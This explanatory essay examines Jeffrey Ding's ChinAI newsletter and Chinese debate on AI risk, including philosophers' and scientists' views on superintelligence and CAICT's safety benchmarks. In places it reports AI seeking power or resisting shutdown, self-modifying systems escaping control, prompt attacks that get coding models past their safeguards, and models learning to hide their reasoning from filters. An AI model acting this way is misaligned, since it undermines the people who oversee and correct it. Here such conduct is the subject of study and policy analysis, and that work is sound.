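# Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter and the Chinese debate on AI risk

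## How ChinAI chooses and translates Chinese writing on AI

ChinAI is an English-language newsletter about artificial intelligence in China. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, has written it since 2018 and had reached issue #365 by July 2026. Most issues centre on his translation of a single Chinese text, such as a trade-press article, a think tank's white paper or a philosopher's essay. Many of the texts concern the risks of AI, from intrusive surveillance to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. English readers can use the archive to explore how broad and frank the Chinese discussion of those risks is, though what they find depends a good deal on how texts get into the newsletter.

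Ding moved from Shanghai to Iowa City at age three and later spent a semester at Peking University. He started ChinAI as a graduate student at Oxford, where he led research on China for the Governance of AI Program at the Future of Humanity Institute. He is now an assistant professor at George Washington University. In Wiblin and Harris's *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* (2020), he joked that fluency in Mandarin meant he could put things into Google Translate and correct them afterwards. He also said about 60 percent of his reading on Chinese AI was in Mandarin.

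In the *ChinAI Newsletter* audio feed, Ding calls the project a bet that on many questions the best-informed people are Chinese people writing in Chinese. Few outsiders read them. In *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI*, Ding (2019) observed that Chinese outlets translate and analyse big Western developments within a day or two, while little is translated in the other direction. A podcast host at the McKinsey Global Institute compared this imbalance to a one-way mirror.

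### The belief Ding set out to correct

In March 2018, *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding 2018) listed as a myth the view of many Western observers that China had little or no discussion of AI ethics or safety. The paper's other three myths were that the central government's 2017 plan started China's AI push, that policy is monolithic and top-down, and that China was winning an AI arms race. As evidence of Chinese discussion of ethics and safety, Ding cited a new book from the research institute of the internet company Tencent. One chapter discussed the Asilomar AI Principles, a Western list of guidelines for safe AI, in detail and called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells". He also cited Chinese researchers who were helping to translate a report on ethical design from the IEEE, an international engineers' association. Other Chinese AI leaders, he noted, dismissed calls for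 regulation and what they saw as philosophizing.

A few months later, Ding devoted a whole issue, *The Bostrom of China?*, to an essay on superintelligence by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang. He told readers to drop the "fiction" that no such discussion was happening in China.

Ding's weekly translations can refute the claim that nobody in China discusses AI risk, because one counterexample is enough. They are weaker evidence of how large or deep the discussion is, and Ding has been more guarded about that. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a June 2023 interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, he said that Chinese discussion of long-term safety was "not as robust and deep" as in Western countries. Here he had something closer to a sample, since he and a co-author had looked at about 20 Chinese large language models. They found that about half came with a section on ethics, governance or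 safety, mostly about bias, fairness and toxic content. He added that somebody needed to do the work more systematically.

### From a week's reading to a feature

Every couple of months, Ding lets readers help choose what he translates, in issues titled "Around the Horn" after an American sports talk show. *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, ChinAI issue #365, explains the process. Ding scans what he calls his usual sources for pieces from the past week or so and writes short previews of ten that interest him, each with a link to the Chinese original. Readers vote for the next week's feature translation by replying to the email or commenting on the post. Paying subscribers get no additional content, but their votes carry extra weight, though Ding does not say how much.

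In ChinAI's *Around the Horn (21st episode)*, Ding wrote that this format reflects the whole purpose of the newsletter. Still, with 26 rounds in 365 issues, readers can have picked at most about one feature in fourteen. The last four rounds were in issues #342, #350, #358 and #365, and Ding made the choice himself in the weeks between. Chance also plays a part, since he had never heard of Zhao Tingyang until a friend passed the essay along.

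The translation usually goes in a public Google document, and the takeaways go in the newsletter. The document for Anne's *In the AI era, is translation already dead?* (2024), an article from the Chinese edition of the *Financial Times*, is typical. It gives the author, source and date, describes the translation as "informal and unofficial", and is open to comments. Readers who know Chinese can check the translation against the original.

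Ding and his readers disagreed in the vote that led to issue #343, in the winter of 2025–26. One candidate was a report on AI governance from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Another was an article titled "The People who Resist AI", which Ding wanted to win. He wrote in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that the vote went "overwhelmingly" to the CAICT report, and that he could always trust his readers to choose "the nerdy white paper". He translated half of the report's slides that week, promised notes on the rest, and said he might cover the losing article another time.

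Readers as well as Ding influence what ChinAI translates. In this vote, they chose from ten pieces he had already picked and overruled his preference. Their choice moved the archive toward the state, since the report's four authors have affiliations that include CAICT, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. Judging by its title, the losing article would have brought in people who seldom write white papers. One vote doesn't establish a pattern, but readers with a professional interest in AI policy will tend to want official documents, and anyone who later counts the archive will find more official voices for that reason.

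### Where the texts come from

The texts come from varied sources, few of them ministries. Issue #365 previewed ten texts, including one from CAICT on its latest safety tests of AI agents. Several came from technology and business media such as Huxiu, which mixes user-submitted articles with its own, and Leiphone, which Ding already used heavily in his first year. Others came from a software developers' community, a science magazine founded by Chinese and Chinese-American scientists, and *Beijing Cultural Review*, a journal of political and cultural thought. One was from a small commentary account that Ding said he had followed since 2021 but hadn't browsed closely.

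Most of this reaches him through WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, where institutions and individuals run public accounts that work like blogs. Ding's feed for the May 2026 round links to nine Chinese pages, eight of which are WeChat posts. They include CAICT test results, a *People's Daily* commentary and business journalism. Some WeChat accounts belong to "self-media" (individuals and small teams who publish for themselves) and others to the party's newspaper, so readers can infer little about who published an article from its appearance on WeChat.

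Sources like these produce a lot of writing about companies. The front page of Ding's *ChinAI Newsletter* listed twelve issues from March to early June 2026. Judging by their titles, six were about companies or computing power, one was about CAICT's safety tests, and one was about surveillance in universities. The other four were two voting rounds, an essay by Ding, and the "Year 8" review of 6 April, in which he drew eight lessons from the past year.

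### What a translated archive can prove

If ChinAI translates an essay that warns against building superintelligence, then someone in China wrote that essay and someone there published it. Such evidence has been enough to disprove the myth of 2018. It doesn't show how common the view is, because the view's share of the archive depends on both how often people publish it and how likely Ding and his readers are to choose it.

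The share of ChinAI features that warn of catastrophe depends on how Ding selects articles as well as on how common such warnings are in his sources. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 percent of the articles in his sources warn of catastrophe, and that such an article is ten times as likely as any other to become a feature because it is striking. Warnings would then make up about 17 percent of the features (0.02 × 10, divided by 0.02 × 10 + 0.98). If such articles were only a tenth as likely to be chosen, they would make up about 0.2 percent. The archive does not record what Ding read and passed over, so readers cannot tell these cases apart from the archive alone. For the same reason, the fact that ChinAI ran only one issue on safety tests in the spring of 2026 is weak evidence that Chinese writers had little to say about safety.

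The archive also cannot include what was never published. Ding urged people to read Chinese sources, but he acknowledged to Wiblin and Harris that foreign correspondents get stories that are missing from some of China's censored media. Authors may also leave things out without being ordered to, and a translator cannot restore what they omit. Published writing can still be critical. Ding has translated Lao Dongyan, a Tsinghua University professor who criticised facial recognition in the Beijing metro, and he suggested in the *Asterisk* interview that academics may be more protected when they say such things. If he is right, an archive with many professors in it would make public speech in China look freer than it is for most people.

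### One word for safety and security

Another difficulty is that Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, as the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains. In English, safety means preventing harm in general, while security usually implies an adversary. A Chinese paper with AI *anquan* in its title might be about machines that escape human control, hackers, or chatbots that produce politically forbidden text.

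The last of these is a substantial part of the official meaning. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated a group of Chinese national standards on the *anquan* of generative AI. According to CSET's *Translation Snapshot*, the standards reflect the leadership's concern that such tools may output content the Communist Party finds objectionable. English readers would probably not expect that from the phrase "AI safety standards".

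Analysts disagree about how far the Chinese and Western meanings now overlap. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that the ambiguous term in Chinese policy documents has begun to include international concerns such as existential risk. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, goes further, writing that China cares about "the same safety risks as us". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution about that conclusion and cites a safety pledge that Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024 as an example of partly imagined agreement. Caution seems right when the word is the only evidence, because it is consistent with Sheehan's reading but doesn't establish it. To tell what a given document means by the term, one has to look at the risks it lists.

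Ding usually writes "safety/security", which preserves the ambiguity, but he doesn't always do so. In the headline of issue #351, he writes that CAICT is launching "AI Safety Evaluations", while in the link to the Chinese announcement below it he calls them "AI Safety/Security Assessments". Readers who skim the headlines see only the narrower, more familiar word. The fuller translation suits the CAICT report in #343 well, because the report covers both black-market hacking tools and "value alignment lapses", roughly a system's failure to keep to human values.

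### Ding's doubts about short timelines

On 26 May 2026, Ding devoted ChinAI issue #360, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, to his own views on AI risk. The issue is an essay rather than a translation. It attacks an Anthropic paper that describes two possible worlds in 2028, one where the United States has a commanding lead in AI and one where China is neck and neck with it. Ding first objects to the date. He writes that he has worked on AI governance since 2017, and that people have been telling him the whole time that artificial general intelligence is two years away.

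Ding's second objection rests on his academic work, which finds that general-purpose technologies spread slowly through economies and armies. Electrification, for example, changed militaries over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He argues that if AI also affects national power only after ten years or more, the case for cutting China off from advanced chips is weaker, because the controls could push China to build its own in that time.

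Ding concedes that AI might differ from earlier technologies, "especially if recursive self-improvement accelerates capabilities development and diffusion". Recursive self-improvement means AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. But he points to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers set out to build a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop", and they had to reorganise their own jobs around directing the agents. Ding says it will take time to repeat such adjustments across a whole economy.

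A reader who admired Ding's book commented that, apart from one sentence, the essay dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, and called this an analytical mistake. The criticism has force, because the OpenAI example concerns how fast organisations can absorb AI, not how fast AI itself improves. The more AI speeds up AI research, the weaker Ding's first objection becomes, since a date that was always two years away in the past could then arrive. His second objection would be weakened less, because models could improve much faster than before while hospitals, factories and armies still took years to reorganise around them.

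These views could affect what ChinAI translates, most easily when Ding picks ten articles from a week's reading. Someone who regards talk of imminent superintelligence as dogma may find a Chinese version of it less interesting than a good story about chips. But Ding also wants to show that Chinese people do discuss AI safety, which gives him a reason to notice such pieces. His record doesn't fit either tendency neatly. He gave Zhao's essay a full issue in 2018. In #343 he complained that CAICT's published safety results had shrunk since 2024, when they covered whether models seek power, and in #365 he was still recommending the tests as "worth following closely". To find out whether his doubts affect his choices, someone would have to compare everything his usual sources published over several weeks with the ten articles he chose each week.

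## Philosophers and scientists on superintelligence

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, wrote the essay that Ding cited in 2018 as proof of a Chinese debate. A professor of political philosophy told Ding that Zhao was very influential in China and that she often read his work. Zhao separated near-term worries about AI from the long-term danger of superintelligence, which he regarded as a threat to human existence.

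Zhao had four near-term worries. One was the dilemmas of self-driving cars, which he distinguished from the trolley problem, the puzzle in which a bystander can divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. One difference is that the bystander decides on the spot, while a carmaker has to set the rule in advance for every car it sells. Zhao also worried about unemployment, and argued that Marx had failed to predict high technology. In another essay he played this worry down, because societies had absorbed the job losses from the industrial revolution, automation and the internet. His other two worries were AI weapons and estrangement between people.

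### Where Zhao locates the danger

Zhao (2019) argued in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* that the danger of AI will come from its self-consciousness, not its capacity. On this view, a machine that beats every human at Go or diagnosing disease is still a tool. It becomes a threat once it can reflect on its own system and remake it with new rules, especially if it can invent a language as versatile as human language.

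Zhao doubts that machines will reach this point just by becoming more powerful. He compares a computer to a system of mathematical axioms, which yields theorems but does not by itself yield statements about the system. The logician Kurt Gödel had to supply a technique for producing those. Zhao reasons that a computer that follows preset rules similarly won't reflect on them unless scientists build in that ability.

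One weakness of the analogy is that programs that read and rewrite their own code are common, and hardly anyone thinks they are conscious. If a machine can change its own rules without self-consciousness, the danger Zhao describes could arise without the warning sign he tells people to look for.

### Energy, self-destruction and tianxia

In the 2018 essay, Zhao set out conditions that humanity would need to meet to be safe from a superintelligence. One is boundless energy, for instance from extremely efficient solar power, so that humans and machines don't compete over resources. He assumes that scarcity would be a main cause of conflict. Abundant energy would remove one cause, but an AI could still want the same land or metals as people do, or resist being switched off. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes the security researcher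 Fang Binxing, who warned in 2020 of AI systems that harm people to defend their "right to survive". Zhao's later work also counts against the energy condition. In the 2019 paper he wrote that all hostility is based on human desires and values, and that AI would be most dangerous if it learned them. An AI with human desires might, like people, still want more when resources were abundant.

Zhao also wants engineers to build in a kind of bomb that destroys an AI system if it tries to modify its own programming. In *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review of Zhao's 2022 book, Xuejian Zhou explains Zhao's reasoning that an AI with free will could rewrite its programs and society's norms to suit its own needs, so humans have to stop it before it starts.

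The mechanism works only if engineers can distinguish running a program from altering it. That is hard with neural networks, which learn by adjusting numerical weights while the surrounding code stays the same. A strict trigger would destroy any system that learned from experience, while a loose one would miss a gradual change in behaviour. An AI could also write a second program without the bomb, leaving its own unchanged. In 2023, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose signatories include Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, recommended a less automatic approach. Crossing certain red lines would require the immediate shutdown of an AI system and all its copies, and governments would keep the capacity to carry it out.

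A self-destruct mechanism gives no protection against a developer who leaves it out, so Zhao proposes a political solution. He calls for *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), a world order that stands above any state and secures peace and shared interests among many cultures. Xuejian Zhou reports that Zhao believes only such a system can manage the world's technological risks, mainly by using global authority to limit dangerous behaviour. Zhao's premise is that individually rational decisions do not add up to a rational decision for humanity. For example, a company or government that holds back may lose to one that does not.

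That premise is plausible, and one can accept it without accepting tianxia. The claim that only a world system would be enough is harder to defend. Participants in the International Dialogues noted in 2024 that scientific and governmental coordination helped avert nuclear catastrophe in the Cold War, when no world authority existed. China's government has also asked for less than Zhao does. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supports discussions within the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. Tianxia would also have to be in place before superintelligence arrives, and rival powers have shown little interest in it.

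Other Chinese scholars draw different political lessons. According to Reading the China Dream, a website that translates Chinese intellectuals, the political theorist Ren Jiantao also thinks current politics is inadequate to the coming technological risks, but sees more and better democracy as the only solution. Tao Dongfeng, a professor of Chinese literature, goes further in *Beware the Authoritarian Biopolitics of the AI Age*, presenting AI as both a path to a new techno-totalitarianism and a tool of it. Anyone who shares that fear has reason to distrust a global authority with power over technology. The introduction to the English version calls Tao's essay courageous because the state surveils and cracks down on people like him. Some Chinese academics are this candid, but their candor seems to carry a personal risk that Zhao's proposal does not.

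Zhao has since become less confident about remedies in general. In June 2026, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) at Fudan University published his comment on a new book about superintelligence. He wrote that all response strategies have shortcomings and "may prove ineffective".

### Philosophers who are less alarmed

Zhao is influential but not typical. Bing Song, who directs the China center of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, reports in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that many Chinese philosophers are not convinced that machine intelligence will exceed that of humans. Song offers a cultural explanation for why there has been less panic in China than in the West. Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place humans at the top of the universe, and the ancient *Book of Changes* treats constant change as normal. Daoist teaching already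 includes many immortals, so a digital being could be just another kind of super-being. Some Confucian and Daoist scholars have considered treating AIs as companions or friends.

This may well describe scholars trained in those traditions. It is doubtful as an account of Chinese opinion more generally, because most people in a large Chinese survey said that AI at or above human level would threaten human existence.

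Han Shuifa, a philosopher at Peking University, rejects pessimism about superintelligence, though he grants in *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the age of artificial intelligence"; Han 韩, 2019) that it could dominate, enslave or even destroy humanity. He argues that people raise their own intellectual abilities as they invent and improve AI, and that from now on they must consciously promote their own evolution. Zhao sees this same ambition as the source of the problem, because he considers gene editing and AI both products of the modern belief that humans may remake themselves however they like. Han's optimism also depends on machines not improving much faster than humans do.

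Chinese readers could follow such arguments in a newspaper before ChinAI existed. *人工智能* ("Artificial intelligence"), published in the Shanghai daily *Wenhui Bao* (文汇报) in July 2017, was a debate between two humanities scholars and two natural scientists. Yu Hai, one of the humanities scholars, said that many people had begun to worry about human dignity after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Ke Jie 3–0 that May. He listed the defeat with earlier blows to human pride from Copernicus, Marx and Freud. Wei Hui, one of the scientists, said in answer to a different question that people had seriously underestimated how complex human intelligence is.

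### Tan Tieniu's lecture to the legislature

In 2018 Tan Tieniu had the chance to put these questions to the state directly. Tan, a professor of computer vision and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured on AI to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the congress's annual sessions. ChinAI published a translation of part of the lecture, and the DigiChina project then published the completed translation.

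Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, told the legislators that there was an "angel camp" and a "devil camp" on AI. He did not side with the devil camp, which considers AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He described as common misconceptions the beliefs that AI is about to surpass human intelligence completely and that robots will rule the world within 30 years. He said such ideas would harm the development of AI, and he wanted better public education to get rid of "panic". He based his view partly on the fact that AI was then very weak at abstraction and reasoning, an argument that is less convincing now.

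Tan did name risks, saying AI might lead to "loss of control over security", along with loss of privacy, moral standards and ethical order. "Security" here is probably a translation of *anquan*, and the rest of the list suggests he had more ordinary failures in mind than machines escaping human control. He also raised discrimination, the legal status of AI systems and the danger of an investment bubble.

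He was franker about China's shortcomings. He called its AI legislation and risk management "relatively lagging", and contrasted them with Western efforts such as the Asilomar AI Principles and the founding of OpenAI. He counted 1,325 high-quality papers on frontier topics from the United States and 248 from China. He also criticised local governments, companies and venture funds that had rushed into AI without realistic plans. These admissions show that a senior scientist could tell legislators unwelcome things, but he probably risked little by making them, because they supported his request for more basic research, which is what his academy does.

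### Three scientists who talk about losing control

Other senior scientists have taken advanced AI more seriously than Tan did. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* discusses Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, using mostly Chinese-language sources. Many of these are speeches given to Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad, so the three were probably not just trying to reassure foreigners. But the essay covers them because they are among the most vocal on safety, so their views can't be taken as typical of the profession.

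Huang is a professor at Peking University and chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory. In 2015 he wrote an article about a machine "superbrain". He saw no fundamental barrier to building one, since engineers could copy the brain's functions in faster hardware. He thought the machine could then run indefinitely and improve itself. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than humanity, though he admitted that nobody could yet know whether people would meet "angels or devils".

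In 2021, Huang and six co-authors published one of the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability in all areas. They traced the risks to models nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". Their account of the risks resembles Western work, but their proposed solutions are muddled. They present evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AI human values, then say in the next paragraph that using them to recreate those values would be extremely difficult.

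Huang signed the March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, which called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. By mid-2025 he preferred stronger defences to slower progress. He said that one should not blunt a spear because it is too sharp, but should build a better shield. He didn't renounce the letter, and someone could consistently support a short pause and then heavy spending on defence. However, his laboratory, BAAI, has not been a major producer of safety research.

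Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is among the most active Chinese organisations in AI safety research and tests models for dangerous capabilities. Under his "AI-45° Law", safety and capability should advance equally, so that a line plotting one against the other rises at 45 degrees. The slogan is useful, but it can't serve as a rule until somebody decides how to measure safety and capability and what counts as an equal step on each scale.

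Zhou and his co-authors also arranged safety methods in a ladder. The bottom rung is basic methods such as fine-tuning a model on good examples, the middle rung is methods that let people intervene in a system, and the top rung is methods by which the system reflects on its own values. The essay on the three scientists objects that the ladder includes goals, such as understanding a network's inner workings, as though they were finished techniques. Zhou has since called for "making safe AI" instead of "making AI safe", but SafeWork-R1, the main model in that effort, is trained in much the usual way.

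Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who helped found the field of AI in China, worries about control at a much lower level of capability than Zhao does. In a 2022 speech he said that people used to expect to lose control of robots only when the robots came close to human intelligence, but that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary." He meant that engineers can't reliably predict or correct what neural networks do. This is a weaker loss of control than being unable to stop a machine, because anyone can still switch off a crude system. But it directly challenges Zhao's claim that the trouble starts with self-consciousness. Zhang has also warned about superintelligence, and has predicted "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops subjective consciousness. He is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason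 to stress such risks.

### Chinese replies to the pause letter

In early April 2023, the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily* published reactions to the letter from several academics. Unlike Huang, who had signed it, they were largely dismissive. One objection was that GPT-4 only does what humans tell it to. Another was that self-awareness is the crucial threshold and GPT-4 was nowhere near it. One academic compared human intelligence to the speed of light, as a limit that computers can't pass.

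The academics' argument from self-awareness is close to Zhao's. They agreed with him about where the danger begins, but not about whether it was worth preparing for so early. Zhang's point about crude machines applies to both positions. The comparison with the speed of light is weaker, because there are physical reasons for that limit, whereas Huang had given several reasons in 2015 to expect machines to overtake the brain. Neither side needed to take its position from the government, and the dispute looks much like the one among Western researchers at the time.

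### How typical the worried voices were

Wasil and Durgin collected Chinese statements about AI, looking only for ones that acknowledged extreme risks or security threats. In one paper they quote, Peking University computer scientists called catastrophe the default result of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. They also quote Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who warned that a superintelligence might see humans the way humans see ants. Wasil and Durgin say they did not try to describe the debate over how likely such risks are, and a collection of quotations like theirs can't settle how many Chinese experts agree with Huang or Zhang.

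Zeng and Sun's survey, *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, offers better evidence, though it is now old. They collected 1,032 valid responses between May and July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. They defined strong AI to include both human-level AI and superintelligence. About 29 percent of respondents were AI scholars or worked in AI research and development, and 63 respondents held honours from BAAI or Chinese professional associations.

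| View of strong AI | All respondents | Those with academic honours |
|---|---|---|
| It poses an existential risk to humans | 68% | 72% |
| It should be developed | 77% | 79% |
| It can coexist harmoniously with humans | 69% | 69% |

If everyone answered both questions, at least 45 percent of respondents thought both that strong AI poses an existential risk and that it should be developed (77 + 68 − 100). Many respondents worried about superintelligence, but usually without opposing its development. Asked about risks in their own words, respondents most often mentioned AI that people cannot control, and those with honours also raised Zhao's fear that machines would compete with humans for resources. People working in AI were less likely than others to see an existential risk. Humanities and social science scholars were the least supportive of development, with about 64 percent in favour,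 but the survey included only about 55 of them.

These shares probably overstate how worried Chinese scientists were. The researchers posted the questionnaire online and passed it around on WeChat, so people already interested in strong AI were more likely to answer. They also didn't ask for a probability in the question about existential risk, so respondents could answer yes whether they saw a 1 percent chance of extinction or thought it nearly certain.

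Zeng and Sun also suggest that Chinese respondents expected strong AI somewhat later than foreign experts did, but their figures do not establish this. They report that 89 percent chose either a date or "after 2120", and compare this with a foreign survey in which 90 percent of AI scholars expected it by about 2109. "After 2120" has no end date, so the Chinese figure mostly shows that about a tenth of respondents did not expect strong AI at any time.

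Developers raised narrower concerns when they wrote about their own systems. The ethics sections that Ding and his co-author, Jenny Xiao, found alongside Chinese language models in 2023 were mostly about bias and toxic content. This is compatible with the survey, since a researcher can answer "yes" to a question about existential risk and still leave the subject out of a technical paper. A reader of the essay on Huang, Zhou and Zhang found a similar pattern in a CSET map of scientific papers. Only eight clusters of AI safety research had a Chinese share above 10 percent, and they were mainly about attacks on models, explainability and safe reinforcement learning.

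Superintelligence has become a more established academic subject in China since then. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, 2026), a June 2026 Fudan University report on artificial superintelligence, lists participants from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and a national standards institute. Its lead author, the philosopher Yang Qingfeng, had argued in *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis* (Yang, 2025) against the common view that narrow AI leads smoothly through general intelligence to superintelligence. Zeng Yi told China Daily in February 2026 that developers should build safety into the "genes" of a superintelligence and should not lower guardrails for the sake of a model's capabilities.

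*中國人工智能立法* (2026) ("AI legislation in China"), a sceptical article in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, warns that "risk anxiety", including the fear that AI will one day rule over humans, could come to dominate regulation. It traces many of the risks to a mismatch between what a system can do and how intelligent it is, and argues that the law should match both to the task instead of working through a list of dangers.

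## Government-linked safety tests and company pledges

By April 2024, a Chinese safety test covered some of the fears that Chinese philosophers and scientists had raised. That month CAICT published the first results of its AI Safety Benchmark, which it runs with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). Ding (2024) covered the results in ChinAI issue #261, *First results from CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark*. The benchmark's topics included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity".

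For items of this kind, testers usually give a model a question or scenario and grade its reply. A question about power might be whether the model wants more computing resources than its task needs, or whether it would try to avoid being switched off. A question about anti-humanity might be whether the world would be better without people. The scores measure a model's answers about itself, which may differ from its behavior when it controls real tools. Developers can also raise the scores easily by training a model to give the approved answer.

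The English label for the first item is uncertain. Another translation of what appears to be the same item reads "appeals for rights", and the Chinese words for power (权力) and rights (权利) are both pronounced *quanli*. An AI asking for rights is a different concern from an AI trying to gain control, so the item may not match what Western researchers call power-seeking.

Most of the benchmark was more ordinary. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which Ding co-wrote, reports that CAICT tested more than 20 items. One was hazardous chemicals, which CAICT put under illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. This item checks whether a model produces forbidden text but does not measure whether the model makes a chemical weapon easier to build than a search engine does.

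### Ding's check and his retraction

In mid-2025, Ding examined whether three Chinese safety benchmarks were still being updated (ChinAI #315, *Abandoned?*). SuperCLUE, a benchmarking group, had launched a safety test in September 2023 but had not added models to it since January 2024, though it still updated its other tests about weekly. Flames, a test of models' values from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, had not changed since December 2023. Only CAICT, which ran the third benchmark, was publishing new results every quarter.

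Ding added that "abandoned" was probably too harsh, since he might have missed something and developers can run such tests themselves. Three benchmarks are also a small sample. AI Safety in China's *2024 in Review* recorded more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations. Others followed, such as *LiveSecBench* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a continuously updated test for Chinese-language applications. The Shanghai AI Laboratory let Flames lapse but published a broader study of severe risks in July 2025.

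Ding also criticised CAICT, concluding that the scope of its benchmark had shrunk. The results for the last quarter of 2024 covered how well 16 models withstood attacks, while those for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. He repeated the criticism in January 2026, but that spring he wrote in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (issue #351) that he had been wrong, because he had missed CAICT's detailed tests of coding models.

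Ding was harder on himself than the dates warrant. CAICT released the coding results in July 2025. Issue #328 came out on 15 September, so at one issue a week #315 must date from around mid-June, before the results were released. By January 2026, though, the criticism of CAICT's testing was out of date, and English readers who relied on ChinAI had a poorer impression of that testing than CAICT's publications supported.

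The coding tests also don't replace the topics that had disappeared, because they measure whether a model will help write malicious software, which has little to do with whether it seeks power. The benchmark had changed in focus more than it had shrunk. Its 2026 version is broader again, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Version 2.0 adds "frontier risks", the severe dangers that the most advanced models might pose.

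### Fifteen coding models and few names

CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu's GLM series and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model as controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk.

CAICT published the full results in November 2025, and *AI Safety in China* summarised them. People without expertise could get working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. Models refused fewer than 40 percent of requests that used advanced prompt attacks, which are written to get round safeguards. They resisted 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

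These are frank figures for a state think tank to publish about leading Chinese companies, but Ding found that CAICT had anonymised most of its results. Eleven models were medium or high risk, and DeepSeek and Zhipu had only six models in the test between them, so at least five of the eleven must be Qwen models. Readers can't tell from the totals which company made the two high-risk models.

Anonymity also makes some findings hard to interpret. CAICT reported that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model rose by 200 percent when testers tried to induce it. That means the rate tripled, but it could have risen from 1 to 3 percent or from 20 to 60 percent. Outsiders can't repeat the test to find out which, because the model isn't named.

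CAICT has reasons to stay on good terms with companies. It invited them to register their models for its 2026 tests and planned to issue certificates afterwards. Lingua Sinica, a newsletter on Chinese media, notes that Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI research institute, also holds a leading post in the AIIA and is secretary-general of the ministry's AI standards committee. *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety benchmark that CAICT researchers developed with researchers from Alibaba, one of the companies CAICT tests. Needing permission to test can't be the explanation for the coding models, because they are open-source and anyone can download them.

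Anonymous scores also appear outside China. MLCommons, an international industry consortium, withheld names in its Chinese-language test, as its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* shows. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, did name a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, in a published assessment. This was easier than naming an American company would have been, because CAISI doesn't depend on the cooperation of Zhipu, the model's developer.

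CAICT doesn't always protect companies. Its November 2025 report names DeepSeek's R1 as having a flaw that Peking University researchers found. The short prompt "The distance between two paths in a tree" could make the model reason endlessly.

Two other rounds of tests reflected poorly on the whole industry. In the hallucination test that Ding covered in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* (issue #343), all fifteen models had rates above 10 percent. In the second quarter of 2026, CAICT tested "Claw-class" agents, which carry out tasks on a user's computer, as OpenClaw does. According to ChinAI, CAICT found that the agents' content security was generally controllable, apart from some hallucination, but that they had high rates of harmful behaviour in other areas. One plausible reason is that Chinese developers have had years of practice at controlling what models say,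 which the law requires, but much less at controlling what agents do.

### Safety tests and political control

CAICT and Ant Group, a financial technology company, jointly tested the largest version of DeepSeek R1. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the testers found "sensitive categories" in 6 percent of these reasoning processes. CAICT called this a "new type of content security risk".

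The finding illustrates how two kinds of safety work overlap. A filter that checks only the final answer will miss both dangerous instructions in the reasoning, such as how to make a poison, and passages about banned political subjects. Ding doesn't define "sensitive categories" in his summary, so the 6 percent could be mostly one or the other, and readers can't tell which without knowing what the testers asked. Developers could train a model to keep forbidden material out of its reasoning, but this may teach it to hide the steps that reveal what it is doing.

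The national standard on generative AI combines the same concerns. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, released it in March 2025, and it took effect that November. China Media Project reports that it lists 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". This category covers undermining national unity and social stability, endangering national security, and promoting terrorism and extremism. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly.

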